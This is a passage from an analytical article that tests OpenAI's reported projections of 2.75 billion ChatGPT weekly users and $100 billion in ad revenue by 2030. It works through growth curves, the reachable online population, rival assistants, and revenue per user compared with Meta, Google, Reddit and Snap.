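The logistic curve has three unknowns: the ceiling, the speed and the starting position. Two counts can fix only two of them, so a curve with any ceiling above 1.2 billion can pass exactly through both counts. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is right.

The counts in between do little to show which ceiling is right. For late February 2026, the curve gives 944 million weekly users with a ceiling of 2 billion and 932 million with a ceiling of 4 billion. OpenAI rounds its counts to the nearest 50 or 100 million, which is too coarse to detect a difference of 12 million. By the end of 2030, the two curves are 1.15 billion apart.

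Both curves also give about 1.1 billion users for the end of July 2026, when ChatGPT had about 1 billion. An S-curve's percentage growth falls steadily, but ChatGPT's slowed and then picked up again. The formula therefore describes a possible long-run shape but fits the most recent months poorly.

Small changes to the inputs move the ceiling that OpenAI needs. The ceiling falls from 3.25 billion to about 3.1 billion if the 1.2 billion count dates from the end of September instead of early November, and to about 2.9 billion if the latest count was 1.3 billion. It rises to about 3.6 billion if ChatGPT had 850 million users in October 2025 instead of 800 million, because its growth since then would have been slower.

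Adding a third count makes it possible to estimate a ceiling, but the estimate is unreliable. The counts for February 2025, October 2025 and November 2026 fit a curve with a ceiling of just under 1.3 billion, which would mean that ChatGPT has almost stopped growing. The counts for the end of July 2025, late February 2026 and late September 2026 have no solution, because ChatGPT grew by 29% in the first seven months and 33% in the next seven. Changing the February 2026 count from 900 million to 920 million gives a ceiling of 9.8 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

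So the ceiling has to come from other evidence, such as how many people are online in countries where ChatGPT operates and how many of them already use it. The curve can still be used to find how high the ceiling must be for OpenAI's assumption to hold.

### Counts that would be on course

The three methods give different paths from 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026 to 2.75 billion at the end of 2030. The table shows the number of users on each path at the end of every year in between.

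| Path (all calculated) | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage, 22% a year | 1.51 billion | 1.85 billion | 2.25 billion |
| Constant number, 31 million a month | 1.63 billion | 2.01 billion | 2.38 billion |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 3.25 billion | 1.70 billion | 2.12 billion | 2.48 billion |

If the deadline is the start of 2030, OpenAI needs between 1.63 billion and 1.77 billion weekly users at the end of 2027, and between 2.11 billion and 2.26 billion at the end of 2028.

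A count below 1.5 billion at the end of 2027 would be behind on every path, and one above 1.7 billion would be on course or ahead on all three for the later deadline. A count in between, such as 1.55 billion, is harder to judge. It would keep OpenAI on the constant-percentage path, but that path leaves the largest gains until last, with almost 500 million new weekly users needed in 2030 alone. ChatGPT gained as many in the year to February 2026, when it was much smaller and had far more people left to recruit. The S-curve row is the better guide for anyone who expects growth to slow as the audience gets larger, and 1.55 billion would be 150 million short of it.

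OpenAI tends to announce round numbers when it passes them, not at the end of the year, so the date of the next large milestone may be the earliest useful test. ChatGPT would pass 1.5 billion weekly users in July 2027 if growth follows the S-curve, in August if it adds the same number of users each month, and in December if it grows at a constant percentage rate.

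## Whether 2.75 billion people can be reached

To reach 2.75 billion weekly users by the end of 2030, OpenAI would need about 61% (calculated) of the people aged 13 or over who are likely to be online by then in countries where it offers ChatGPT. Facebook has reached at least as large a share of its own potential audience, so a single product can reach that share. But Facebook took about eight years to grow from 1 billion users to 2.75 billion, and OpenAI is allowing itself little more than four.

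### Counting the people ChatGPT could reach

The usual starting point is the yearly estimate of people online from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The calculation then removes the people who can't or mustn't use ChatGPT:

1. **Everyone online.** ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet.
2. **Less China.** OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* put the number of internet users in China at 1.30 billion in October 2025. That leaves 5.0 billion.
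3. **Less other places without ChatGPT.** Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Syria, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Hong Kong and Macau are all missing from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. Multiplying each place's rate of internet use by its population gives about 270 million people, half of them in Russia. That leaves 4.7 billion.
4. **Less children under 13,** the minimum age in OpenAI's terms. They account for roughly 900 million of those still in the total, which leaves 3.8 billion.

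Teenagers stay in the count because OpenAI lets them use ChatGPT, even though it does not show them ads.

| People online (calculated after the first row) | 2026 | 2.75 billion as a share | 2030 | 2.75 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 6.3 billion | 44% | 7.1 billion | 39% |
| Less China | 5.0 billion | 55% | 5.8 billion | 47% |
| Less other places without ChatGPT | 4.7 billion | 58% | 5.5 billion | 50% |
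| Less children under 13 | 3.8 billion | 72% | 4.5 billion | 61% |

The 2030 column is based on an assumed growth rate of 3% a year in the number of people online. Growth was 3.3% in 2025 and 2.9% the year before, according to ITU (2025), and the rounded totals for 2025 and 2026 also imply about 3%. That would put 83% of the world online by 2030 if the population keeps growing at 0.8% a year, the rate given in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). China's total stays at 1.3 billion because more than nine in ten people there are already online and its population is shrinking.

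The 72% figure makes the target look harder than it is, because it divides an audience for 2030 by the population of 2026. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 31% of the people it could reach today. To reach 2.75 billion, OpenAI would have to add 1.55 billion users, or nearly half of the 3.3 billion reachable people who would otherwise not be using ChatGPT in 2030. The S-curve that reaches 2.75 billion by 2030 needs a ceiling of about 3.25 billion, which is also 72%, but of the reachable population in 2030.

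### How firm the estimate is

Excluding children changes the result more than excluding China does, and the number of children online is the least reliable figure in the calculation. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) summarizes United Nations estimates of 2.0 billion children aged 0 to 14, including 647 million under 5. That leaves an average of about 135 million children for each year of age from 5 to 14. Subtracting the 13- and 14-year-olds leaves about 1.7 billion children under 13, roughly 1.5 billion of them in countries with ChatGPT.

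It is unclear how many of those 1.5 billion are in ITU's total. ITU (2025) warned that household surveys of internet use rarely include children under five, so its totals should be treated with caution. The 6.3 billion is 76% of the whole population, including babies, so it in effect counts some infants. The estimate of 900 million assumes that 60% of the under-13s are in the total. That is below the average of about 70% for these countries, because children make up more of the population in poor countries, where fewer people are online.

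Removing only children aged 5 to 12 subtracts about 550 million and gives a share of 66% for 2026. Removing all under-13s at the average rate subtracts 1.1 billion and gives 76%. For 2030, the two methods give 56% and 64%.

China's official count of internet users is much lower than the one used here. It was 1.125 billion at the end of 2025, or 80.1% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). This is the wrong figure to subtract from ITU's world total, which is based on a rate of about 92% for China, though it may be the better measure of internet use there. Subtracting it would leave some 175 million people in China among those ChatGPT could reach.

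The number of people online worldwide is uncertain too. ITU has already raised its 2025 estimate from 6.0 billion to 6.1 billion. Its figure for internet use in low-income countries rose from 23% in its 2025 edition to 32% in its 2026 edition, probably more because of revised data than new users. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) counts 6.15 billion people online and growth of only 0.9% over the past year, although it warns that reporting delays make growth look too slow. If ITU's total grew by only 0.9% a year, OpenAI would need 68% of the reachable population in 2030.

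ITU counts anyone who has been online in the past three months, so some of its internet users are not online every week and could hardly be weekly users of ChatGPT. That makes 2.75 billion harder to reach, but OpenAI counts accounts and browsers rather than people, which makes it easier. If a tenth of the 2.75 billion were duplicates, OpenAI would need about 2.5 billion people, or 55% of those it could reach.

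People in excluded countries can also get around the restriction with software that disguises their location. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend their accounts, and it has not said whether its headline user counts include these users.

### How earlier products reached this size

Four consumer products offer a comparison, though only Facebook published figures often enough to show when it passed 2.75 billion users. The dates below come from the companies' announcements and results.

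| Product | About 1 billion | About 2.75 billion | Years between (calculated) | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | October 2012 | Autumn 2020 | 8 | Month |
| YouTube | March 2013 | Unknown; 2 billion by May 2019 | Unknown | Month |
| WhatsApp | February 2016 | Between February 2020 (2 billion) and April 2025 (3 billion) | 4 to 9 | Month |
| Instagram | June 2018 | Between October 2022 (2 billion) and September 2025 (3 billion) | 4 to 7 | Month |
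| ChatGPT, as projected | August 2026 | By 2030 | 3.4 to 4.4 | Week |

If WhatsApp and Instagram grew evenly between their last two milestones, WhatsApp took about eight years to go from 1 billion to 2.75 billion users, and Instagram took about six and a half. OpenAI's schedule for ChatGPT is faster than either. ChatGPT also reached its first billion users faster, taking 44 months from launch, compared with 49 for TikTok and 92 for Instagram, according to The News in Data.

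The comparison makes the older products look larger because they counted monthly users, while OpenAI's target is weekly. Facebook had 2.74 billion monthly users in September 2020 but only 1.82 billion daily ones. It did not publish a weekly figure, which must have been between the two. When Facebook last gave both numbers, for December 2023, it had 3.07 billion monthly and 2.11 billion daily users. Facebook therefore may not have had 2.75 billion weekly users even almost twenty years after it opened, and OpenAI expects to reach that number about eight years after ChatGPT's launch.

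OpenAI's target looks more modest as a share of the people it could reach. Around 4.6 billion people were online in 2020, about 1 billion of them in China, which blocks Facebook. Facebook's monthly users that year equaled about 76% of everyone online outside China, and its daily users about 51%. ChatGPT's 2.75 billion weekly users would equal 47% of people online outside China in 2030. All three percentages include children in the online population. Facebook's true shares were lower because its count included duplicate and fake accounts, but it clearly held an audience of about the proportion OpenAI is assuming.

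Whether conditions now favor faster growth is harder to judge. Phones and internet connections were scarcer in 2012, which slowed Facebook's growth because many of its later users could not have joined earlier. But Facebook also had a steady supply of new internet users to draw on. Some 2.2 billion people came online between 2012 and 2020, more than the 1.75 billion users Facebook gained over the same period. Only about 800 million are likely to come online between 2026 and 2030, and some of them will be children or live in places without ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to find at least half of its new users among people who have had internet access for years but don't use ChatGPT weekly.

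The products also spread differently. People joined Facebook and WhatsApp because their friends and relatives were there, and each new member made it more awkward to stay away. ChatGPT is about as useful whether or not a person's friends use it. That makes it easier to start using alone, but also easier to leave, because people don't lose touch with friends and family when they stop.

### Where ChatGPT's new users live

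Africa and Asia have had the fastest relative growth in ChatGPT's weekly users since July 2023, according to regional data OpenAI published in June 2026. Weekly users have also grown faster in countries that rank lower on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, than in richer ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since 93% of people in high-income countries already use the internet and few are left to bring online.

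OpenAI's charts show each region only as a multiple of its own starting level, and OpenAI does not publish the regional totals, so readers can't tell where most of the new users are. For example, a hypothetical region that grew 20-fold, from 2 million users to 40 million, would have added 38 million people, while one that grew only sixfold, from 50 million to 300 million, would have added 250 million.

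Data on language and gender give a better idea of who has yet to join. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown the most, and each language has at least a million users. People with typically female names now account for most use worldwide. But use is still heavily male in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, so women there are one of the larger groups OpenAI could still attract.

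India has the largest online population open to ChatGPT, at roughly a billion people, or about 70% of the country. Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, second only to the United States. That was about a ninth of ChatGPT's total and about a tenth of Indians online (calculated). If half of Indians online used it weekly, India would add another 400 million users, a quarter of what OpenAI still needs to reach 2.75 billion.

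OpenAI has priced ChatGPT to attract these users. It launched the Go plan in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, before offering it in most other countries. That November it began giving a free year of Go to Indian users who signed up during a promotion. The first of those free years were due to end in November 2026. Users who decline to pay can return to the Free plan and still count as weekly users, so the end of the offer is a bigger risk to subscriptions than to audience size.

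Rivals have made equally generous offers. Google arranged with Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, to give eligible Jio customers 18 free months of its paid AI plan, and the search startup Perplexity made a similar deal with Jio's competitor Airtel. Indian users can therefore try several good assistants without paying.

Elsewhere the obstacle is often the cost of getting online. According to ITU, 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so coverage is no longer the main barrier. In the least developed countries, though, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, compared with a global median of 1.2%, and in low-income countries only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. Even if ChatGPT were free in these places, people would still have to pay for the data to use it. New users there would also bring in less ad revenue, since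 advertisers pay much less to reach people in poorer countries.

### Rivals for the same people

Three of ChatGPT's competitors have reported audiences of about a billion, and all three come built into products that people already had.

| Assistant | Reported audience | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 1.2 billion | Week | December 2026 |
| Google's Gemini | 1 billion | Month | About August 2026 |
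| Google's AI Mode | More than 1 billion | Not given | September 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | May 2025 |

Gemini's figure comes from The News in Data's tally of company announcements. Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, reached a billion monthly users 20 months after launch, but Meta has published no total since. Sensor Tower put Anthropic's Claude at about 245 million monthly users in May 2026, and xAI's Grok had 117 million in March, according to a stock market filing.

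AI Mode is the chatbot version of Google's search engine. Battelle (2026), in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT*, argued that Google became the largest consumer AI company almost overnight when it built AI Mode into ordinary search in May, because more than a billion people soon began using it. He did not say over what period he counted these users. ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by the time he wrote, so these figures are at most evidence that the two have about the same number of users.

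Company counts of built-in assistants are hard to interpret because people can trigger one without choosing to. Battelle described typing longer questions into Google and getting AI Mode. Outside estimates suggest that deliberate use is lower. In May, when Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Using the same method, it estimated about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, two-thirds more than for Gemini.

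Even so, built-in assistants could limit ChatGPT's growth. Someone who gets a decent answer from the search box or from WhatsApp has little reason to install another app, and the people OpenAI still has to win haven't felt the need for one so far. Many of them will come online with an Android phone that already has Google's software on it. Google can also afford to serve them all. Battelle once doubted that Google could offer a free chatbot at the scale of its search engine, but he changed his mind because AI Mode runs on small, fast models that cost far less to operate than the most capable ones.

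The other possibility is that people will use several assistants, as they do with social media. The average social media user visits 6.7 platforms a month, according to DataReportal, which is how Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and Instagram could all grow past 2 billion users. The audience for AI seems to have expanded in a similar way. DataReportal put the monthly users of AI platforms at 3.24 billion in October 2026, up 57% in a year, though it warns that the figure may not represent unique individuals. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 50% over nearly the same period, so it roughly kept pace while its rivals grew. ChatGPT's sudden gain of 200 million users came in August and September, just after Google had put AI Mode in front of everyone who searches.

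Few surveys directly measure whether people use more than one chatbot. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. ChatGPT was the most popular at 59%, followed by Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. The percentages for all six chatbots in the survey add up to 128%, or an average of two for each teenager who used any (calculated). This suggests that many teenagers use more than one chatbot, though teenagers in one rich country are a poor guide to adults in India or Nigeria.

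Social media is still an imperfect comparison, because people use Instagram and WhatsApp for different things. ChatGPT and Gemini can answer the same question, and a person only needs to ask it once. People might also use a second-choice assistant only once or twice a month. Google and Meta would count them, because they report monthly users, but they would be missing from OpenAI's weekly count most weeks.

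OpenAI's assumption more or less requires that people use several AI assistants. If ChatGPT had 2.75 billion of the 4.5 billion reachable people in 2030, only about 1.8 billion would remain, so any rival with more users than that in those countries would have to share some with ChatGPT. Google and Meta each have products with far more than 1.8 billion users, and both are adding AI to all of them. On the evidence so far, people are more likely to use several assistants than only one. The greater risk for OpenAI is that people who have not yet started using an assistant will usually come across a built-in one first.

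### People who do not use AI

The number of such people depends on what a survey counts as AI. The research firm GWI found that 85.2% of online adults use some form of it, DataReportal reports, but GWI's definition includes the AI summaries at the top of Google's results and the AI features in office software and in tools such as Grammarly. Many of those people may never have opened a chatbot, so counting only the remaining 15% as potential new users would badly understate both ChatGPT's room to grow and the number of people who would have to change their habits.

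Surveys with a narrower definition find far more non-users, even among the young. UNICEF (2026) surveyed internet users aged 12 to 17 in ten countries, about 1,000 in each, and found that the share who had ever used AI ranged from 18% to 50%. The countries include Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Pakistan, where ChatGPT is available and OpenAI needs to grow. These teenagers were already online, so the low rates show that access alone does not produce users. But the many who have not tried AI could start at any time, and many of them will be adults by 2030.

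PYMNTS found that 83% of AI users had tried ChatGPT at least once. If that holds widely, most of OpenAI's remaining growth would have to come from persuading occasional users to return every week and from reaching people who don't use AI.

China gives some idea of how quickly the second group can shrink. Official figures reported by Xinhua show that 602 million people there were using generative AI at the end of 2025. That was 42.8% of the population, up from about 18% a year earlier, and 54% of the country's internet users (calculated). Those users were spread across many Chinese products, since OpenAI doesn't serve the country. By 2030 OpenAI would need about 50% of internet users, on the same basis, across all the countries where it operates. China's experience makes that level of adoption believable for AI as a whole, but OpenAI is counting on reaching it with its own products alone,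 and with people who use them every week.

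## How much ad revenue per user the projection implies

If OpenAI earns $100 billion from ads in 2030 and has 2.75 billion weekly users, that works out to $36.36 per user for the year, or about $3 a month. OpenAI's documents reportedly put the figure at nearly $60. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI divides its ad revenue by about 1.7 billion users instead of 2.75 billion, but it has not published the definition it uses.

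Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) contains both figures used to calculate the $36. Using the $102 billion that The Information reported would give $37. The calculations below keep each revenue figure with the numbers reported alongside it, so they pair $100 billion with the 2.75 billion users and $102 billion with the reported amounts per user.

### The reported figures of $3.50, $12 and $60

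Shopifreaks, summarizing The Information's report on the documents, wrote that OpenAI expects average ad revenue per user of $3.50 in 2026, $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030. Eric Seufert, a digital advertising analyst, repeated the 2026 and 2030 figures in Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?*. Neither says which users the figures cover. Seufert made clear that it was his own reading to treat the $60 as "globally, blended", an average across all regions.

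The figures circulate second-hand because The Information's report is behind a paywall. The free opening of a column that The Information's Martin Peers wrote the same day repeats the revenue totals but gives no amounts per user. Two retellings agree on $3.50 and $60, so a copying error in those figures is unlikely. The $12 figure comes only from Shopifreaks, which assigned the $11 billion of revenue to the wrong year in the same passage.

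If the reported $60 per user applied to all 2.75 billion weekly users, ad revenue in 2030 would be $165 billion, about 60% more than OpenAI projected. Multiplying the two figures is an easy mistake because both appear in coverage of the projection. Dividing the reported revenue by the reported amount per user is safer and gives the number of users OpenAI must have counted.

| Year | Ad revenue, The Information | Reported revenue per user | Users counted (calculated) | Weekly users at year-end on a steady path (calculated) | Counted users as a share |
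|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.4 billion | $3.50 | 690 million | 1.09 billion | 63% |
| 2027 | $11 billion | $12 | 920 million | 1.38 billion | 67% |
| 2030 | $102 billion | Nearly $60 | 1.7 billion | 2.75 billion | 62% |

On the steady path, weekly users grow 26% a year, from 900 million in February 2026 to 2.75 billion at the end of 2030. OpenAI may have assumed a different path, so the shares for 2026 and 2027 are rough. Rounding also adds some uncertainty. If "nearly $60" means $58, for example, the 2030 count is 1.76 billion, or 64% of weekly users.

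Even so, counting a little under two-thirds of weekly users would explain all three amounts, so the $60 is unlikely to be simply a mistake. Any explanation would have to account for why the count leaves out more than a billion people in 2030 and about the same proportion of users in 2026.

### Which users OpenAI may be counting

Excluding paying subscribers from the user count raises the $36 per user only slightly. OpenAI had earlier expected 8.5% of weekly users to pay in 2030, and excluding them gives about $40. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M*, relayed a newer, higher forecast of 306 million consumer subscribers in 2030, and excluding all of them gives $41.

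Most of those subscribers should stay in the count anyway, because the Go plan carries ads. According to The Information, OpenAI forecast that Go would have 112 million subscribers in 2026, while Plus, which has no ads, would fall by 80% to about 9 million. Go would then account for 92% of subscribers. If it kept that share in 2030, about 24 million subscribers would be on plans without ads, and leaving them out would raise the $36 per user by 33 cents.

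Using the year's average user count instead of the year-end count doesn't close the gap either. The growth paths that reach 2.75 billion users at the end of 2030 average between 2.5 billion and 2.6 billion over that year, which gives $38 to $40 per user. An average of 1.7 billion would require ChatGPT to start 2030 with about 650 million users, roughly half what it has now, and then quadruple that number in twelve months.

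The two adjustments together explain only part of the difference. Subtracting all 306 million subscribers from an average of 2.5 billion users leaves 2.2 billion. Revenue of $102 billion would then be about $46 per user. To explain the rest, another 500 million people would have to be excluded.

Counting only ad-eligible users could remove that many. Mobile Dev Memo put the eligible share of American Free and Go users at roughly 85%. If that share held worldwide, 2.3 billion of the 2.75 billion weekly users would be eligible, and revenue per eligible user would be $44. The remaining difference could come from countries where OpenAI shows no ads. If weekly users average 2.5 billion in 2030, 80% of them live in countries with ads, and 85% of those are eligible, ads would reach 1.7 billion people and bring in $60 from each. The 80% is an illustrative assumption, but not an extreme one.

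This explanation works less well for 2026. Ads had reached only seven countries by late June, according to The Next Web (2026). Seufert's figures imply that no more than about 120 million Americans were eligible in the spring, since roughly 15% of ChatGPT's 920 million weekly users lived in the United States. SiliconANGLE reported that the large expansion came only on August 31. Even if 200 million people had been eligible from January to August, and 85% of weekly users worldwide from September, the average for the year would be about 470 million, well short of 690 million.

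OpenAI made the forecast before most of this happened, though, and may have planned a faster expansion. It may instead have used the number of eligible users it expected in December, which could easily be 690 million. Or it may have counted everyone who met its age and plan rules, including people in countries where it was not yet selling ads.

A daily count would fit the steady proportion better. If about 62% of weekly users opened ChatGPT on a typical day, OpenAI would have 1.7 billion daily users in 2030, and there would be no reason for that share to jump when ads reached a new country. Meta divides its revenue by daily users, so a company comparing itself with Meta might do the same. Facebook's daily users were 69% of its monthly users in December 2023 and must have been a higher share of its weekly users, so 62% is possible for a popular product. But OpenAI announces weekly totals,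 and neither retelling mentions daily users.

The difference could also arise because the $60 includes shopping commissions as well as ads. The figure could then apply to all 2.75 billion users, but $63 billion of the $165 billion, more than a fifth of everything OpenAI expects to earn in 2030, would have to come from something other than ads. Shopifreaks describes the $60 as ad revenue, so this explanation also requires that description to be wrong.

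Ad-eligible users and daily users are therefore the two most likely explanations. The definition in OpenAI's documents is not public, and nothing reported so far shows which is correct.

### Why the definition matters

Revenue per user can vary several times over depending on which users are counted. OpenAI's projected $2.4 billion in ad revenue for 2026 equals $3.50 for each of 690 million users, or about $20 for each of the 120 million Americans who could see ads in the spring. *OpenAI*, a review of the company by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, assumes $2 to $3 per free user and estimates revenue of $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion a year, which implies about 850 million free users. That estimate is close to OpenAI's projection despite the lower revenue per user because it counts more people.

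Actual ad sales were running at an annualized $3 billion in early December, according to EconoTimes, or $2.50 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $3.50, which covers a smaller group of users and a full year's revenue, so the gap of almost 30% doesn't by itself show that OpenAI is behind.

The definition also affects how OpenAI can reach $60. If it divides ad revenue by all weekly or daily users, opening a new country to ads raises revenue per user. But if it counts only people who can see ads, opening a country also adds users to the count, and may lower the average if advertisers pay less there. The rise from $3.50 to $60 would then have to come entirely from showing each person more ads or charging advertisers more for them.

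OpenAI would earn $36 a year from each weekly user if it showed them each about 3,600 ads, or ten a day, at a CPM of $10. Earning $60 from each of a smaller group of 1.7 billion would take 6,000 ads a year, or 16 a day. At a CPM of $60, which OpenAI was reportedly charging in the spring, earning $36 would take about 600 ads a year, or 12 a week. Seufert thinks that price "almost certainly couldn't hold" if OpenAI had far more ad space to sell. Occasional users would see fewer ads than these averages, so heavier users would have to see more.

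### How much of the growth comes from users

OpenAI projects that its ad revenue will grow fortyfold from 2026 to 2030. If weekly users grow about threefold from the 900 million of February 2026, revenue per weekly user would have to grow about thirteenfold, from $2.78 to $36.36.

Subtraction doesn't clearly divide the projected $97.5 billion increase in ad revenue between user growth and higher revenue per user. If only the number of users grew, ad revenue would rise from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, a gain of $5.1 billion. If only revenue per user grew, ad revenue would reach $32.7 billion, a gain of $30.2 billion. Those gains total about $35 billion. The other $62 billion or so appears only if both grow, because the new users would also bring in the higher amount.

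Counting doublings avoids this problem. A quantity that grows fourfold has doubled twice, and one that grows eightfold has doubled three times. When two quantities are multiplied, their doublings add up. The number of doublings is a logarithm, and it need not be a whole number.

| 2026 to 2030 (all calculated) | Multiple | Doublings | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 3.06 | 1.6 | 30% |
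| Revenue per weekly user | 13.1 | 3.7 | 70% |
| **Ad revenue** | **40** | **5.3** | **100%** |

User growth accounts for less than a third of the revenue growth under each set of figures. Its share is log(3.06) ÷ log(40), or 30%, using any base as long as it is the same for both logarithms. With 1 billion users as the starting point, the share falls to 27%. With the figures from OpenAI's documents, it is 24%, because the implied user count grows only 2.5-fold, from 690 million to 1.7 billion, while revenue per user grows 17-fold.

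If OpenAI added no users, it would collect $32.7 billion, about a third of the projected revenue, not the 70% that user growth's 30% share might suggest. The shares measure how much each part has to grow, and revenue per user has to grow much more than the number of users. Seufert also concluded that revenue per user is the main thing OpenAI has to raise. He saw plenty of room for improvement because its ads were still "fairly primitive" in April.

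The reported $3.50 per user for 2026 isn't directly comparable with the $36.36 for 2030, because the first figure covers 690 million users and the second covers 2.75 billion. Comparing them makes it look as if revenue per user has to rise only tenfold. Multiplying that 10.4-fold rise by the threefold growth in users gives revenue growth of about 32 times, not the projected 40.

Ad revenue per user would have to grow 103% a year, slightly more than doubling every year, to go from $3.50 to $60 in four years. Seufert's article gives 151% a year as the growth implied by $60 per user, but that is the rate for total ad revenue.

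### If users or revenue per user fall short

The table shows ad revenue in 2030 for different audiences and amounts per user. Each total counts every user in that row's audience, and the last column gives the revenue per user OpenAI would need to reach $100 billion.

| Users counted in 2030 | At $10 each | At $20 each | At $36 each | At $60 each | Needed per user for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
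| 1.5 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | $54 billion | $90 billion | $67 |
| 2.0 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $72 billion | $120 billion | $50 |
| 2.75 billion | $27.5 billion | $55 billion | $99 billion | $165 billion | $36 |
| 3.0 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | $108 billion | $180 billion | $33 |

All of these amounts are calculated. The $60 column is the most likely to mislead. If OpenAI's $60 applies to only 62% of weekly users, it averages about $37 across all weekly users, so the $36 column is more appropriate for a weekly count. At $36 each, 2 billion weekly users would bring in about $72 billion, not $120 billion.

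If OpenAI misses its user target, revenue per user must rise by a larger percentage than the shortfall. With 2 billion weekly users, 27% below the target, OpenAI would need $50 from each instead of $36, an increase of 37.5%. With 2.2 billion, where the slow growth of mid-2026 would lead, it would need $45 from each. User growth alone cannot make up for low revenue per user. At $20 each, OpenAI would need 5 billion weekly users, more than the 4.5 billion people it could reach by 2030.

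The table assumes every user brings in the same revenue, so it probably overstates how much a shortfall in users would cost. The people OpenAI has yet to reach live disproportionately in countries where advertisers pay little. If the last 750 million users would have brought in only $10 each, losing them would cost OpenAI $7.5 billion and leave it with $92.5 billion, well above the $72 billion in the table. But the other 2 billion would then have to bring in about $46 each, so OpenAI would depend even more on the users it can most easily sell to advertisers.

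In *The Actual Bull Case for OpenAI's Ad Growth*, an advertising newsletter article, Borow and Druger (2026) called OpenAI's projection "delusional" and estimated that with 1.5 billion weekly users, the company could realistically earn at most $60 billion to $75 billion from ads. That is $40 to $50 per user, more than the $36 in OpenAI's projection. They objected to the number of users. They gave no calculation for the revenue, so their range is weak evidence that $40 or more per user is achievable.

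The number of users and the revenue per user also affect each other. OpenAI can raise revenue per user by showing more ads, but Seufert warned that this could drive people away and limit the audience's growth. If OpenAI went from $36 to $40 per user and lost 10% of its 2.75 billion users as a result, its ad revenue would fall slightly, to $99 billion.

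## How that revenue per user compares with Meta, Google and smaller platforms

If OpenAI earned $36 from each weekly user in 2030, that would be about 65% to 80% of what Meta earned per weekly user in 2025, and about seven and a half times what Reddit earned. If fewer than about 65% of ChatGPT's weekly users open it on a typical day, OpenAI would have to earn more from each day of use than Meta did in 2025 to reach $36.

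### Revenue per user at five companies

The 2025 figures for Meta (2026), Pinterest (2026), Reddit and Snap come from the companies' own results, with Snap's taken from *Fourth quarter revenue increased 10% year-over-year to $1,716 million*. The figure for Google's ad revenue comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Projects Steep Advertising Growth, Targeting $100 Billion by 2030*.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Average users | Period counted | Revenue per user |
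|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $294.7 billion (ads) | Not published | – | At least $61 (calculated) |
| Meta | $196.2 billion (ads) | 3.49 billion (calculated) | Day | $56.29 (calculated) |
| Reddit | $2.06 billion (ads) | 112 million (calculated) | Day | $18.49 (calculated) |
| Reddit | $2.06 billion (ads) | 426 million (calculated) | Week | $4.85 (calculated) |
| Snap | $5.93 billion (all revenue) | 470 million (calculated) | Day | $12.62 (calculated) |
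| Snap | $5.93 billion (all revenue) | 934 million (calculated) | Month | $6.35 (calculated) |
| Pinterest | $4.22 billion (all revenue) | 586 million (calculated) | Month | $7.21 |
| OpenAI, projected for 2030 | $100 billion (ads) | 2.75 billion | Week | $36.36 (calculated) |

Meta's own figure is $57.03 per daily person, the sum of four quarterly amounts that InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive* quotes from the company's annual report. Without the $2.6 billion that Meta's apps earned from things other than ads, the figure is $56.29.

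Google doesn't publish a count of its users, so the table gives a minimum revenue per user. About 4.8 billion people outside China were online in 2025, and if all of them used Google, it earned $61 from each. The $61 includes money from ads Google places on other companies' websites, which made up about $7.8 billion of its $82.3 billion in fourth-quarter ad revenue (calculated from the totals in Marketing Dive).

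Snap's total includes subscriptions. Ads made up 86% of its revenue in the fourth quarter, so its ad revenue was roughly $11 per daily user. Reddit's year-end release gives user counts only for the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, so the table uses the average of the two counts.

Snap and Reddit report revenue per user by quarter, which is easy to mistake for a yearly figure. Reddit's $5.98 covers only the fourth quarter of 2025, while Meta's $57.03 covers a full year. Multiplying a fourth-quarter figure by four overstates the yearly figure, because advertisers spend most around the holidays. For Snap, it gives $14.48, about 15% more than the company earned per daily user over the whole year.

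Meta's revenue per user is also still rising. According to its results for the second quarter of 2026, revenue was 28% higher than a year earlier, while daily users had grown by only 3%. In 2030, $36 will probably be a smaller fraction of what Meta earns per user than it is today. The rise helps OpenAI's case a little, since it means advertisers are willing to pay more for each person they reach.

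### Converting between daily and weekly users

Revenue per daily user is higher than revenue per weekly user because fewer people use a product on any one day than over a week. Reddit earned $18.49 per daily user and $4.85 per weekly user from the same ads.

Dividing ChatGPT's $36.36 per weekly user by the share of those users who open ChatGPT on a typical day converts it to revenue per daily user, the basis used for Meta. OpenAI has not published that share, so the table uses several possible values.

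| Daily users as a share of weekly users | Where the share comes from | Revenue per daily user (calculated) | Multiple of Meta's $56.29 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
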